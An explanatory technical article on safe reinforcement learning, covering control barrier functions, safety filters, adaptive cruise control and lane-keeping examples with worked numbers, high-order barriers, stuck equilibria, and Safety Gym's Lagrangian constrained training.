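# Barrier Functions as Safety Margins for Action Selection in Reinforcement Learning

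## Safe sets, barrier functions and constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Errors are harmless in a board game, but on a car or a walking robot they can wreck the machine or injure someone nearby. This can happen early in training, long before the agent has learned to avoid them.

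A barrier function is a tool from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, for preventing such failures one action at a time. It gives every situation a score, usually written h, which is positive while the system is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. A safety filter (some papers say "shield") changes or blocks any action that would make the score drop too fast, before the machine carries it out. Constrained reinforcement learning instead records harm as a cost and trains the agent to keep the average total below a limit. Researchers call both approaches "safe reinforcement learning", and some systems combine them, but their guarantees differ because the filter checks every action, while the limit applies only to average harm.

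### An agent that can fail

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses the cart-pole, a standard teaching problem. A pole is hinged on top of a cart that runs along a track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The agent fails if the cart runs off the end of the track or the pole tips too far.

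The state is all the information the agent needs about the present moment. Here it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is the horizontal force on the cart. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into a probability for each possible action. The nominal action is the one the policy produces before any safety check.

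The reward might be one point for every time step the pole stays upright. Cost is a separate signal that records harm, such as one point for every time step beyond either limit. A designer who combined the two into a single score would have to decide in advance how many upright steps a crash is worth.

Actions have delayed effects, so the agent needs estimates of what is to come. A value function gives the total reward that a policy can expect from a given state onwards, and a Q-function gives the same total for a given state and first action. The matching quantity for harm is the cost-to-go, the total cost expected from now until the end of the episode (one run of the task). *SGPC* (2026), a paper on constrained training, writes it as

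Q_c(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ], starting from state s with action a,

where E means the average over many runs and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes distant costs count for less. Nobody knows these totals exactly in a complicated environment. A critic is a network that learns to predict them from experience, and a cost critic is one that predicts cost-to-go or the chance of failure.

### Safe sets and Nagumo's condition

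The safe set contains the states in which the system must stay, written as all states where a function h is at least zero. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the field by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), defines a controlled system as safe if its safe set is forward invariant.

Writing down the limits of the track does not yet give such a set. Leave the pole aside and suppose the cart can brake at 1 m/s² at most. At 2 m/s it needs two metres to stop. If it is one metre from the end, it has broken no rule so far and will run off the track whatever anyone does. A usable score therefore has to include speed, for example

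h = distance left − (speed towards the end)² / 2,

which comes to 1 − 2 = −1 for the doomed cart. Under full braking this h stays constant, so from any state with h ≥ 0 there is a way to stay safe.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect for a small car on a race track in a six-by-four-metre space. The car's speed can range from 0.1 to 1.5 m/s and it can brake at 1 m/s², so slowing from the top speed to the lowest takes about 1.1 metres. The paper computes the largest possible safe set, which shrinks inward from the edges of the track as the speed increases.

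In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a set is forward invariant. In the form that control engineers now use, a system with fixed behaviour stays in its safe set if and only if

dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

The state can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge, and it cannot cross while h is steady or rising there. The theorem requires h to have a nonzero slope at the edge. If h = −x³ and x moves right at constant speed, the rate of change of h is zero at x = 0, so the system passes the test, yet x leaves the safe set. Nagumo's paper, translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), also contains a stricter test that requires h to rise at the edge. This test rejects the −x³ example, but it also rejects systems that slide harmlessly along the edge.

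For a system with a choice of actions, the condition becomes that at every edge state some available action makes dh/dt ≥ 0. This is mathematically complete but awkward to build a controller on, because it restricts actions only at the edge. The cart may accelerate freely until h reaches zero, and must then brake at once with full force. When h recovers a little, the policy accelerates again until it has to brake again. Engineers call this chatter. Wang and colleagues warn of it in filters that switch to a backup controller only at the edge, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, link it to the sudden jump in the control law. A digital controller also acts only at intervals, so h may be 0.3 at one step and −0.2 at the next, without the condition being checked when h was zero.

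### From penalties to control barrier functions

The word "barrier" comes from optimisation. Suppose a solver must minimise f(x) while keeping x below a limit b. It can instead minimise f(x) − μ log(b − x), where μ is a small positive number. The added term grows without bound as x approaches b, so a solver that starts on the permitted side and keeps lowering the total cannot reach the limit. Shrinking μ brings the solution closer to that of the original problem.

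*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) applied the idea to a new problem, proving that a system whose behaviour is already fixed never reaches an unsafe state. Hybrid systems mix smooth change with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at every possible starting state, is above zero at every unsafe state, and never increases along any path the system can follow. B therefore stays at or below zero along every such path, and the surface where B = 0 separates these paths from the unsafe states. Setting h = −B gives the sign convention used above.

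Certificates are useful because engineers can verify safety without working out every state the system could reach. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* makes this point for nonlinear and uncertain systems. It also covers random systems, for which a certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

A barrier certificate is used to assess a finished controller and doesn't help choose actions. Wieland and Allgöwer introduced the first control barrier function in 2007, which made that choice possible. As Ames and colleagues summarize it in their 2019 survey, each state must have at least one action with dh/dt ≥ 0. Any action that meets this condition is permitted, and the rest are forbidden.

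But this condition is much too strict when applied throughout the safe set. If h is never allowed to decrease, a cart at rest in the middle of the track cannot move closer to either end, even when both ends are metres away.

### The continuous and discrete conditions

The modern control barrier function lets h fall, but more slowly as less of it remains:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = 0.5h, the score may drop by at most 5 per second when h = 10 and by at most 0.5 per second when h = 1. At h = 0 it may not drop at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Integrating the inequality for this α gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−0.5t), so a score that starts above zero can approach zero but never reach it. The rate dh/dt depends on the action through the system's equations of motion, and h is a control barrier function only if at least one available action satisfies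 the inequality at every safe state.

Outside the safe set, the inequality requires the score h to rise. At h = −2, the right-hand side is +1, so h must rise by at least 1 per second. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because noise or modelling errors may push a real machine out of the safe set, and the same rule then steers it back. However, the calculation depends on how accurate the model's equations are. If the real cart brakes less well than the model cart, an action can pass the test and still lower h too fast.

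An h that falls to zero at the edge of the safe set is a zeroing barrier. A reciprocal barrier instead grows without bound there, like the penalties used in optimisation. The simplest is B = 1/h, which equals 10 when h = 0.1 and 1,000 when h = 0.001. Ames and colleagues (2017) limit its growth with dB/dt ≤ k/B for a positive constant k. Substituting B = 1/h gives dh/dt ≥ −kh³, so the permitted rate of decrease in h again falls to zero at the edge. Both kinds keep the system inside the safe set, but zeroing barriers are the usual choice today. Reciprocal barriers produce very large numbers close to the edge, which is inconvenient in real-time hardware, and they cannot be used to guide the system once it is outside.

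Reinforcement-learning agents act in steps, and for them the condition compares the present score with the next one:

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this definition, with a different letter for η, and notes that smaller values keep the state further from the boundary. The proof that it keeps h from going negative takes two lines:

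1. If h(now) ≥ 0, then h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now) ≥ 0, because 1 − η is not negative.
2. Repeating this from a safe start gives h ≥ (1 − η)^k · h(start) ≥ 0 after any number of steps k.

With η = 0.2 and a starting score of 10, the next score must be at least 8. If the score falls to the minimum allowed at every step, it will be 6.4 after two steps, 5.12 after three and about 1.07 after ten. With η = 0.05, it would still be about 6 after ten steps. The score can also stay the same or rise, and if it rises to 12, the next minimum is 9.6.

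The condition also rejects actions that are harmless in themselves. An action that takes h from 10 to 7 leaves the system well inside the safe set, but it is rejected because h must stay at or above 8. The choice of η determines how early the filter intervenes. Setting η = 1 would allow this action, since the next score would only have to be nonnegative, but it would also allow the agent to reach the edge of the safe set in a single step.

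If the continuous condition holds with α(h) = ah for some constant a, the score keeps at least a fraction e^(−aΔt) of its value over a time step Δt. This fraction corresponds to 1 − η in the discrete condition. For steps of a tenth of a second, η = 0.2 corresponds to a ≈ 2.2 per second. Kushwaha and Biron, who count h ≤ 0 as safe and so flip the inequality, point out that the discrete form suits reinforcement learning because it can be evaluated directly on recorded transitions of state, action and next state. But a filter that has to judge an action before it is taken needs a prediction of the next state.

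Finding a valid h is harder than using one. Wang and colleagues report that no universal formula exists, and that different valid choices often give safe sets smaller than the largest one possible. For systems with few state variables, a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest set numerically. In discrete time it solves

V(now) = min{ present distance from failure, best achievable V(next) },

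so V is the closest the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can. This resembles a reinforcement-learning value function, except that it keeps the worst moment of the future where cost-to-go adds all the moments up.

### Budgets, and three kinds of promise

The standard framework for adding up harm is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward, a cost and a budget d. The agent looks for the policy that

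maximises E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

with both totals discounted or not. The usual way to train such a policy, the Lagrangian method, subtracts cost from reward at an adjustable price.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety guarantees on three levels. At the highest level, the system satisfies every constraint at every time step. At the middle level, it satisfies them with at least a stated probability. The lowest level covers methods that only encourage safety. The paper places limits on expected total cost, and therefore constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), at this level.

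The probability of staying safe depends on the time span. Brunke and colleagues state this probability for each time step, whereas Kushwaha and Biron require the state to stay safe through the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. If a system is safe with probability 99.9% at each step and the steps are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a failure.

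A limit on average cost still allows rare episodes with very high cost. If the budget is an average of one unit per episode, a policy that incurs one unit every time meets it, and so does a policy that incurs nothing in 99 episodes and 100 units in the hundredth. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives this weakness as the motive for chance constraints, which cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Chance constraints are harder to work with because whether a policy satisfies them depends on its rare bad episodes.

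*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitable cost, a budget on expected cost implies a probabilistic safety guarantee, although the two constraints are not equivalent. For example, if each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, any episode with a failure has a cost of at least 1. The probability of failure therefore cannot exceed the expected cost, and a budget of 0.05 ensures that at least 95% of episodes are free of failure. The converse does not hold, because a policy that fails in 5% of episodes but spends 100 steps outside the safe set each time has an expected cost of 5, a hundred times the budget. Only a budget of zero guarantees a failure probability of zero, and a policy that meets it is very hard to learn from samples.

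Theorems about training can combine a high-probability guarantee with a bound on expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy chosen during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. The probability is over the randomness in the learning process. Because the bound is on expected cost, any single run of a policy may still exceed the budget, as the paper makes clear.

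A barrier condition provides the highest level of safety guarantee if the run starts in the safe set, the model is correct, and an action that satisfies the condition is always available. When the model is uncertain, designers can assume a bound on its error and require the condition to hold for every error within that bound. Without a trustworthy bound, they can at best show that the system is safe with some probability.

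### What a filter does when an action fails

A filter can respond to a failed check in four ways. Projection replaces the nominal action with the nearest one that passes. Masking removes the failing actions before the policy chooses. Reweighting leaves every action possible but makes the failing ones less likely. A fallback substitutes an action prepared in advance, such as full braking.

Suppose the cart is near the right-hand end and the policy chooses "push right", which fails the check, with probability 0.6. In the table, reweighting cuts that action's weight to a tenth before rescaling, and the fallback is "push left".

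| | Push left | Coast | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Projection | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reweighting | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Fallback | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

Projection moves the probability of each forbidden action onto the nearest permitted one. When the actions are continuous forces, this probability piles up on the boundary of the permitted range, so an agent in training tries those borderline actions far more often than others, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) observe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Replacing forbidden actions with a fallback similarly concentrates experience on the fallback action. Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among safe actions intact, but the filter has to identify a reasonably large set of safe actions at every step, which can be slow. Projection needs only one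 safe action near the nominal one. For many mechanical systems, finding it is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, masking and replacement (with a fallback or a random safe action) on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe throughout. Replacement was the simplest to build and performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a reward penalty each time the filter intervened improved training further. Both tasks are small and have reliable models, so the ranking may not hold for larger problems.

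Reweighting actions instead of excluding them makes sense when the safety check may be wrong. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the margin as the remaining budget minus the predicted cost-to-go. The prediction comes from learned models, which can be wrong, so the main version only lowers the probability of actions with a negative margin. A stricter variant excludes them unless every candidate has a negative margin, in which case it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

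The last resort, taking the action with the lowest predicted cost, differs from the fallback in control theory because even the best available action may lead to a failure. Wang and colleagues describe a filter whose fallback policy can, by itself, keep the system in the safe set indefinitely, and the guarantee for the whole filter depends on this property.

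## Adaptive cruise control: turning a safe distance into a limit on acceleration

Ordinary cruise control holds a car at the speed the driver has chosen. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the car ahead by radar. If that car is moving slower than the chosen speed, the controller cannot maintain both the speed and the distance, so it slows down. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, solved this problem for a lead car at constant speed. In 2017 Ames and colleagues extended the solution to a lead car that accelerates and brakes. The equations of motion are short and well known, so the example shows what a barrier function can do when the model is reliable.

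### The car and its barrier

The model treats both cars as points on a straight road. The state consists of the controlled car's speed v, the lead car's speed v_lead and the gap D between them in metres. The action is the wheel force u, which is positive when the car drives forward and negative when it brakes. For a car of mass M,

M · dv/dt = u − drag, and dD/dt = v_lead − v.

The 2017 paper uses a 1,650 kg car. At 22 m/s, the drag on it is about 231 newtons, which changes the acceleration by only 0.14 m/s². Drag also helps slow the car, so a hand calculation can leave it out. Choosing a force u is then the same as choosing an acceleration a = u/M.

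For the safe distance, Ames and colleagues took a rule of thumb for drivers, "half the speedometer": the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 80 km/h this means 40 metres. One metre per second is 3.6 km/h, so in metric units the rule is D ≥ 1.8v, and the barrier function is

h = D − 1.8v.

Its rate of change follows from the equations of motion:

dh/dt = (v_lead − v) − 1.8a.

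The barrier condition requires this to be at least −α(h). Solving for a gives

a ≤ (v_lead − v + α(h)) / 1.8.

Every term on the right-hand side is known before the car acts, so the barrier condition is an upper limit on acceleration. The limit is this simple because the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor torques do in most robots. The 2014 and 2017 papers mainly use the reciprocal form of the barrier, which also gives a linear inequality. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) applies the zeroing form shown here to the same car.

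Suppose the controlled car is travelling at 22 m/s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and α(h) = h. The limit on the controlled car's acceleration is then (h − 12)/1.8.

| Gap D (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 59.6 | 20 | +4.4 |
| 49.6 | 10 | −1.1 |
| 41.6 | 2 | −5.6 |

At h = 20 the car may still speed up, although it is closing in at 12 m/s. Ten metres later it has to brake gently, and at h = 2 it has to brake very hard.

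### A hard constraint and a soft one

Many accelerations satisfy the limit, and the controller has to pick one that also serves the driver. For this, Ames and colleagues use a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from a goal and which some action can always reduce. Here it is V = (v − v_d)², where v_d is the desired speed. The controller tries to make V shrink at a rate of at least cV, for a positive constant c. At every instant it solves a quadratic program for the acceleration a and an extra number δ:

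minimise a² + pδ²

subject to

2(v − v_d)a + c(v − v_d)² ≤ δ (reach the desired speed),

1.8a ≤ v_lead − v + α(h) (keep the distance).

The number δ makes the speed constraint soft. If the car cannot approach the desired speed at the intended rate, δ grows to cover the shortfall, and the weight p penalizes large values of δ to keep it small. The distance constraint has no such term, so it is hard.

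If a car is travelling at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 22 m/s, the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s, and h = 6, the distance constraint requires a ≤ −2.2 m/s². With c = 10, the value in the 2017 paper, the speed constraint with δ = 0 would require a ≥ 10 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both constraints, so the program would have no solution without δ. With δ, the car brakes at 2.2 m/s² and δ rises to about 49. An earlier method that Ames and colleagues discuss combines the two goals into a single control law and yields no controller when they conflict.

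The program is small enough to solve while the machine is moving. Researchers have run controllers of this type on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars, solving the program 200 to 1,000 times per second.

### Projecting a nominal action

In this program, the speed constraint takes the place of a driver's input. A safety filter needs only the distance constraint and can take its nominal action from any source, including a neural network. When there is one linear constraint, a formula gives the allowed action nearest to the nominal one. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this formula.

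We can write the barrier condition as s + g·u ≥ 0, where u is the action (a list of numbers if the machine has several motors), g is how much dh/dt rises per unit increase in each component of u, and s is the sum of the terms that do not depend on u. For the car, the action is acceleration, so g = −1.8 and s = v_lead − v + α(h). If u₀ is the nominal action, then η = s + g·u₀ is the amount by which u₀ satisfies the condition or, when η is negative, violates it.

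1. If η ≥ 0, the nominal action passes. Its distance from itself is zero and no other action can be nearer, so the filter leaves it unchanged.
2. If η < 0, the filter must add a correction d with g·d ≥ −η. Only the part of d that points along g helps to meet this requirement, and any sideways part makes the correction longer for nothing. The shortest correction is therefore a multiple of g, say d = t·g.
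3. The requirement becomes t|g|² ≥ −η, and the smallest t that meets it is −η/|g|².

In one line, the filtered action is

u* = u₀ + max(0, −η) · g/|g|².

Suppose a policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² in the situation of the first table. At h = 20, η = −12 + 20 − 1.8 = 6.2, so the action is unchanged. At h = 10, η = −3.8, so the correction is −2.1 and the car brakes at 1.1 m/s², the limit in the table. The formula picks the smaller of the proposal and the limit when the action has one component, and removes only the unsafe part of the proposal when it has several.

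The correction grows from zero as η drops below zero, so the control does not jump when the filter activates. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this continuity for u₀ = 0, and for the program with the soft constraint. Their proof requires that g is never zero. If g is zero, no action immediately affects h, and the formula divides by zero.

### When the brakes are too weak

So far the car could brake as hard as the barrier required. The 2017 paper limits both acceleration and braking to 0.25 g, or about 2.45 m/s², for comfort, though a real car can brake much harder in an emergency. At h = 2 the barrier condition requires braking at 5.6 m/s², so no permitted action satisfies the condition and the quadratic program has no solution.

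The car loses the ability to keep its distance earlier than the table suggests. At h = 10 the condition requires braking at only 1.1 m/s², which the car can do. But even if it brakes at the full 2.45 m/s² from then on, h falls to about −1.7 three seconds later. A more lenient α does not help. With α(h) = 5h the car would meet the condition even at h = 2, and would then break the distance rule by a wider margin. With limited brakes, h = D − 1.8v is not a control barrier function, because it leaves out the distance needed to slow down, as the bare track limits did for the cart.

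Ames and colleagues repaired it in 2014 by adding the missing distance. Let b be the strongest permitted braking and suppose the lead car keeps its speed. The controlled car needs (v − v_lead)/b seconds to slow to the lead car's speed, and in that time the gap shrinks by (v − v_lead)²/(2b). The new barrier subtracts this loss:

h_F = D − 1.8v − (v − v_lead)²/(2b), for v > v_lead.

Under full braking, the change in the last term cancels the change in the gap, leaving dh_F/dt = 1.8b, which is always positive. The car therefore has at least one permitted action, full braking, that satisfies the barrier condition at every state with h_F ≥ 0.

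This version is more cautious than necessary because it reserves 1.8 times the present speed for the end of the manoeuvre, when the car will be slower and need less room. In an appendix to the extended version of the 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues derive an "optimal" barrier, which applies the headway rule throughout the braking manoeuvre, and a "conservative" one with a simpler formula. Both also cover a lead car that brakes. For speeds of 22 and 10 m/s and braking limits of 0.25 g, the formulas give the following minimum gaps.

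| Barrier | Assumption about the lead car | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| h = D − 1.8v | Ignores braking limits | 39.6 |
| Optimal | Keeps its speed | 51.3 |
| Conservative (the 2014 formula) | Keeps its speed | 69.0 |
| Optimal | May brake at up to 0.25 g | 82.3 |
| Conservative | May brake at up to 0.25 g | 117.9 |

The required gap triples between the first row and the last, although neither car's speed changes between rows. Most of the increase comes from allowing for the lead car to brake. The rule may fail if the lead car brakes harder than the formula assumes or if the controlled car reacts late. If another vehicle suddenly appears 45 metres ahead, the controlled car starts inside only the first of these sets, so the guarantees for the others do not apply.

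Ames and colleagues simulate a controlled car that starts at 18 m/s, 150 metres behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s, with a desired speed of 22 m/s. With the simple barrier and no force limits, the car speeds up to 22 m/s, later settles to the lead car's speed, and never breaks the headway rule. But it exceeds the comfort limits when accelerating and when braking. With the force limits and a braking-distance barrier, it approaches 22 m/s more slowly, begins to brake earlier, and stays within 0.25 g throughout. The optimal barrier lets the car follow more closely than the conservative one does. The zeroing form produces smoother braking than the reciprocal form.

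Deriving the new barrier took a page of algebra, even for two cars modeled as points on a line. The paper leaves open how to find such barriers for general systems with limited actions. It also does not prove that the control still varies continuously once the force limits are added to the program.

### How α sets the amount of caution

To see the effect of α, suppose the car approaches a lead car at a steady 22 m/s while the lead car holds 10 m/s, and brakes only as much as the barrier condition for h = D − 1.8v requires.

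| α(h) | Gap at which braking begins (m) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| h | 51.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5h | 63.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1h | 159.6 | 0.8 |

Halving α brings the braking within the 0.25 g limit, but the car starts braking 12 metres earlier. With α(h) = 0.1h, the car begins to slow down 160 metres behind a vehicle it could safely approach much more closely, and other drivers would probably pull into the gap. A smaller α also cannot replace the braking-distance barrier. It works in this scenario because the car starts far away, but it leaves states such as h = 2 at 22 m/s inside the supposedly safe set.

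A small α also allows larger violations of the safe distance when the model is wrong. Xu and colleagues simulated a car on a hilly road with a controller that assumed the road was flat. With α(h) = κh, they proved that h can settle no lower than −1.8gΔ/κ, where Δ is the steepest slope. For a 10% slope and κ = 5, this allows the gap to be 35 centimetres too short, and h stayed within the bound in a simulation with these values. They then varied κ from 1 to 10 and the slope from 10% to 40%. Larger values of κ reduced the violations but increased the braking force. Inside the safe set, a large κ lets the car come closer before it brakes, but outside the set it forces a faster return.

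Designers usually fix α in advance, so the same value has to work in heavy traffic and on an empty road. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) lets the condition adapt during operation and reports less conservative behaviour in adaptive cruise control.

### When the action works through several derivatives

The half-the-speedometer rule has a convenient feature that is easy to overlook. It contains the speed, and the wheel force changes the speed directly, so the action appears as soon as one differentiates h. Many safety rules concern position alone. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, replace the headway rule with a fixed minimum gap of 10 metres:

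b = D − 10, with db/dt = v_lead − v.

The acceleration does not appear in db/dt. An action cannot instantly change the car's speed, and therefore cannot instantly change db/dt, so g is zero in the projection formula. The acceleration appears only in the second derivative of b, so engineers say that the constraint has relative degree two.

Their remedy, the high-order control barrier function, applies the barrier condition twice. They define a second score

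ψ = db/dt + pb,

where p is a positive constant. If ψ stays at or above zero, then db/dt ≥ −pb, which is the ordinary barrier condition for b. So it is enough to keep ψ from going negative, and since ψ contains the speed, the action appears in its derivative. Requiring dψ/dt ≥ −pψ gives, for a lead car at constant speed and without drag,

a ≤ p²b − 2p(v − v_lead).

This is again a linear limit on acceleration, so the quadratic program can use it as before. A constraint of relative degree three needs a third score, and so on. Each step can use a different function α, and the paper also tests quadratic functions.

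The guarantee covers only states in which both b and ψ are at least zero. With p = 1 and a closing speed of 10 m/s, ψ ≥ 0 requires b to be at least 10, which means a gap of at least 20 metres. At this closing speed, a car with a 15-metre gap still satisfies the 10-metre rule, but the guarantee does not cover it.

Xiao and Belta also use p to handle limited braking. In their simulation, the desired speed is 24 m/s, the lead car travels at 13.89 m/s, and the braking limit is 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². They leave this limit out of the program and lower p until the car no longer exceeds it, which happens at p = 1 for the linear version. For a car that approaches at constant speed, the hardest braking equals p(v − v_lead)/e, where e ≈ 2.72. This gives 3.7 m/s² at p = 1, which is within the limit, and 7.4 m/s² at p = 2, which exceeds it. Tuning p is much easier than deriving a braking distance for a complicated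 machine, but p has to suit the starting state, and tuning it does not prove that an acceptable action exists everywhere in the protected set.

Where a braking distance is available, it can solve both problems at once. Ames and colleagues show this with lane keeping, where the car's centre must stay within 0.9 metres of the middle of the lane and steering affects its sideways position only through the second derivative. Their barrier subtracts the sideways stopping distance from the room that is left:

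h = (0.9 − offset) − (sideways speed)²/(2a_max),

for a car drifting outwards, with a_max = 0.3 g. At a drift of 1 m/s the stopping distance is 17 centimetres, so the car must begin to correct no later than 73 centimetres from the middle. The squared speed brings the steering into the first derivative, and the stopping distance ensures that the required correction stays within the limit. In a simulation on a curved road at 100 km/h, the car respected both limits.

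### Filtered systems that get stuck

A cruise controller is supposed to settle behind a slow car, but a robot that settles behind an obstacle has failed to reach its target. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that the quadratic program can cause this failure by bringing the robot to a permanent halt at the obstacle's edge.

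In their simple example, the robot is a point on a plane and the action is its velocity. The target is at (0, 0), and a round obstacle with centre (0, 3) and radius 1.5 lies between the robot and the target. Suppose the robot touches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5), and the nominal action is (0, −1), straight down towards the target. A suitable h is half the squared distance from the centre minus a constant. At this point h = 0 and g = (0, 1.5), so η = −1.5. The projection formula gives the correction (0, 1), which cancels the nominal action completely. The robot stops there, where it is safe but will never reach the target.

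Whether a small disturbance would free the robot depends on the nominal controller. In the example, the controller reduces the function 3x² + ½y², which pulls the robot sideways towards the line x = 0 six times as strongly, per metre, as it pulls it down. If the robot moves a small distance x to the right of the top, the sideways pull back to the middle is 6x. The sloping edge of the obstacle turns the downward pull into an outward push of 3x. The inward pull is stronger, so the robot returns to the point where it was stuck. If the pulls were equal per metre, the inward pull would be only x, and the robot would slide off and go round the obstacle. In the paper's simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, ended up at the top of it.

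The barrier condition does not rule out any of this, since a robot stopped against an obstacle never leaves the safe set. Chen and colleagues list two further effects a filter can have on a nominal controller that would otherwise reach its target. The system may circle forever in a closed loop, called a limit cycle, or move away without bound.

Reis and colleagues prevent the halt by rotating the function that pulls the robot to its target. The robot gets stuck only where this pull points directly against the edge of the obstacle. They add another barrier constraint that keeps the pull from lining up this way near the edge, and use the quadratic program to compute the rotation together with the action. They prove that no resting points remain on the edge if the barrier function is convex and the system's actions can push it in every direction. In their simulations, robots from the same starting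 points all reached the target.

Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary filter but tune the nominal controller, the slope of α and the weights that define which action counts as "nearest". Changing the weights can turn a correction that points straight back into one that also leads sideways around the obstacle. In each round of training, the method simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points and penalises trajectories that stay far from the target. Every update keeps the nominal controller stable, so it would still reach the target without the filter. This part of the method applies to linear systems with linear nominal controllers.

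For several obstacles, they merge the separate barriers h₁, …, h_M into one:

h = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M)).

The merged score is never higher than the smallest of the separate scores, so h ≥ 0 still implies that the robot is clear of every obstacle. It is at most (log M)/β below that smallest score, and this gap makes the robot more cautious. With a single barrier, the projection formula applies again, so training does not have to solve a quadratic program at every simulated step.

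With one round obstacle, tuning a linear nominal controller always leaves at least one resting point. The best possible result is a single unstable one, which a robot leaves at the slightest disturbance, and the trained controller appears to achieve this. The hardest test has five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular area. Before training, three stable resting points trapped many of the robots. After training, only unstable ones remained, and every robot in the sample reached the target without leaving the safe set.

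## Safety Gym: pricing cost with a Lagrange multiplier

The cruise controller can test an acceleration in advance because engineers know the cars' equations of motion and have a formula for the safe distance. For many robots they have neither, so the agent must learn from experience which behaviour leads to harm. The Lagrangian method penalises the agent for that harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains profitable. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine, which is the Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

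### Robots, hazards and a budget of 25

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Safety Gym paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat floor with one motor for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with twelve joints. Each robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The obstacles are danger zones marked on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

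Safety Gym has 18 environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities. Nine more have no obstacles and are for debugging. The agent earns reward for approaching and reaching its goal. The cost is 1 at each step where the robot does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so a robot may spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact on average. They chose this number for the first experiments, and later researchers have largely kept it, although the environments have no built-in budget.

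Ray and colleagues address the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. They reply that agents can learn cost functions from human feedback too, and that a rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help with the next. Safety rules are therefore easier to reuse, but the agent still depends on someone having specified them correctly.

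### From a budget to a price

Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its average total cost and d the budget. The Lagrangian combines them into one number:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The training method follows from this in three steps.

1. For a fixed policy, look for the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy is over budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. If it is within budget, the smallest value is J(π), at λ = 0. The policy whose smallest L is highest is therefore the best policy within the budget.
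2. Now reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising J − λJ_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning in which every step pays reward minus λ times cost.
3. Then choose the λ that makes this maximum as small as possible. L changes with λ at the rate d − J_C, so moving downhill means raising λ when cost is above the budget and lowering it when cost is below.

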